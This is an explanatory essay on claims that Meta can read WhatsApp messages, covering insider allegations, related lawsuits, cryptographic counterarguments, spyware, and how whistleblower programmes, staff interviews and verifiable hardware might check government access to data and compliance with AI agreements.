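Much of the case that Meta can read WhatsApp messages comes from unnamed insiders. Former contractors said that they and some Meta staff had "unfettered" access to messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Has Investigated Claims WhatsApp Chats Aren’t Private* (2026). A special agent at the US Commerce Department spent much of 2025 investigating, and early in 2026 he told other federal officials that there was "no limit" to the type of WhatsApp message Meta could view. The department abruptly closed the investigation soon afterwards, according to The Star's *US ends investigation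 into claims WhatsApp chats aren’t private* (2026). One person familiar with the matter said that senior officials had ordered the closure. Without the agent's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it was justified.

In January, WhatsApp users outside the United States sued Meta in San Francisco. They alleged that an employee only had to send an engineer a request to be able to open any user's messages by entering an ID number. Courthouse News' *WhatsApp dodges lawsuit over message privacy* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in July. She wrote that the whistleblowers could stay anonymous, but that the complaint had to give some reason to think they had first-hand or otherwise reliable knowledge. She also refused to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers, because Meta's evidence did not "conclusively preclude" the allegations.

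The plaintiffs filed a new complaint on 4 August, with further allegations from a former Meta contractor. Levine's *WhatsApp Encryption Lawsuits Against Meta* (2026) reports that Meta again asked the judge to dismiss it and that the two sides had finished their written arguments by 22 September. No ruling on that request was publicly known by early December. A similar suit by American users went to private arbitration in July. Texas filed its own case in state court in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, WhatsApp Sued by Texas Over Secure Message Protections* (2026). Meta denies all the claims, and no court has decided whether they are true.

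The cryptographer Matthew Green doubts claims that Meta can read nearly everyone's WhatsApp messages. In Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, he explains that WhatsApp encrypts messages on the user's phone, so Meta would have to make the app send it the keys or a second copy of each message. WhatsApp does not publish its source code, but anyone can download current and older versions of the app and take them apart. The work is difficult and specialised, but researchers have already done it for parts of the app. Green can't rule out a hidden back door, but he thinks Meta would get caught. He discloses that he worked for Facebook as a consultant for about two weeks in 2016.

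The contractors may also have seen real messages without any back door. When a user reports someone, WhatsApp receives the last few messages of the conversation, and one of the lawsuits concerns contractors whose job was to review flagged content. This would not explain the agent's claim that there was no limit. Still, the lawsuits allege mass access since 2016, and nobody has published code that would provide it. The lack of such code is stronger evidence against mass access than ten years without a leak, because researchers can examine the app without risking their jobs or prosecution. It is weaker evidence against a back door that Meta sent to only a few people.

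### What encryption leaves exposed

WhatsApp's encryption does not hide who talks to whom, or when. Apple or Google may be able to read copies of messages in a phone's cloud backup. Meta offers its own encrypted backups, and Help Net Security's *Meta adds proof-based security to encrypted backups* reports that Meta will publish evidence that it has securely installed the hardware protecting them.

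Governments can also use spyware to attack the phone itself, where the messages are readable. EPIC's *Encrypted Messaging Platforms Still Under Attack* describes the market for this spyware, including Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on 1,400 users and won an injunction in 2025. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge refused WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt of the injunction. WhatsApp had relied on one engineer's testimony and withheld much of the detail, which the judge called a "calculated risk". A company that catches a government's hackers may not want to reveal how it did so, which makes its accusation harder to prove.

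Chatbot conversations are harder to protect than messages between people, because the model has to process what the user writes. Some companies now run AI features on hardware that is meant to keep data from the operator and lets a user's phone verify which software is running. WhatsApp uses such a system for message summaries. If AI companies did the same for ordinary chats, researchers could test a promise that nobody at the company reads them. They still could not see what an agency does with a model on a classified network.

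### Whistleblower offices and staff interviews

An insider would have a better chance of being heard at an office set up to receive reports of secret government access. The office could pay rewards, as the SEC's programme does, but it would need its own budget because such cases seldom produce penalties to share. Its staff would need security clearances, the legal right to hear from people under gag orders, and independence from the agencies that receive the data. Rewards alone would probably not be enough, because many of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had moral motives.

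Official complaint channels have occasionally worked inside government. In 2019 an intelligence officer followed the statutory procedure to file a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint past the legal deadline, but it reached Congress and led to impeachment hearings. Deeks calls the case a success but notes that the process seldom works as intended.

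*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways for countries to check that others are following agreed rules on AI. Two are whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI companies' staff. Three use technology, such as security features built into AI chips and devices that monitor the data passing between chips. The sixth is ordinary spying. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are relatively simple and have precedents, while much of the monitoring technology does not yet exist or has unsolved security problems.

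With interviews, employees would not have to decide whether to come forward. If inspectors question everyone on a team, a person who reveals something stands out less, and nobody can leave it to a colleague to speak up. Inspectors can also check accounts against each other for inconsistencies. But interviews work less well when people are good at lying. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, and warn that governments could abuse it.

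The UN inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war show that truthful interviews can also fail to convince. Inspectors had the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but by early March only 10 of the 38 they had asked had agreed to the UN's terms, and inspectors could not be sure that even those 10 were free to speak. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so scientists who denied having them were telling the truth, but their denials did little to persuade governments that already believed otherwise. Interviews are more useful when inspectors can compare the answers with records, such as logs from the chips.

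The proposal covers AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. It might catch a government secretly running a company's model on a huge scale, but it would probably miss a few engineers loosening a model's safeguards for an agency. The other countries in the agreement might also keep what they learned to themselves.

### Which checks still need an insider

Verifiable software comes closest to replacing insiders, because it lets outsiders test a company's promise directly. Records requests can also work without help from staff if the evidence is in a file that an agency must release, and researchers can succeed if it is in an app that anyone can download. A company's own resistance works only when its management objects to the access, so it was no check at AT&T, where management was willing.

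Legislators and whistleblower offices make insiders more effective because they can demand documents that an employee could not safely copy, and they can keep the employee's name out of the press. Transparency reports also help. An engineer who finds a secret data feed to the government may not know whether it is legal, but she can often tell whether it contradicts what her company has published, and a contradiction may give her something to report to the SEC.

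Encryption can also make insiders more important, because a government that wants encrypted messages has to ask for a change to the product. Management would have to hide that change from its engineers and from outside researchers.
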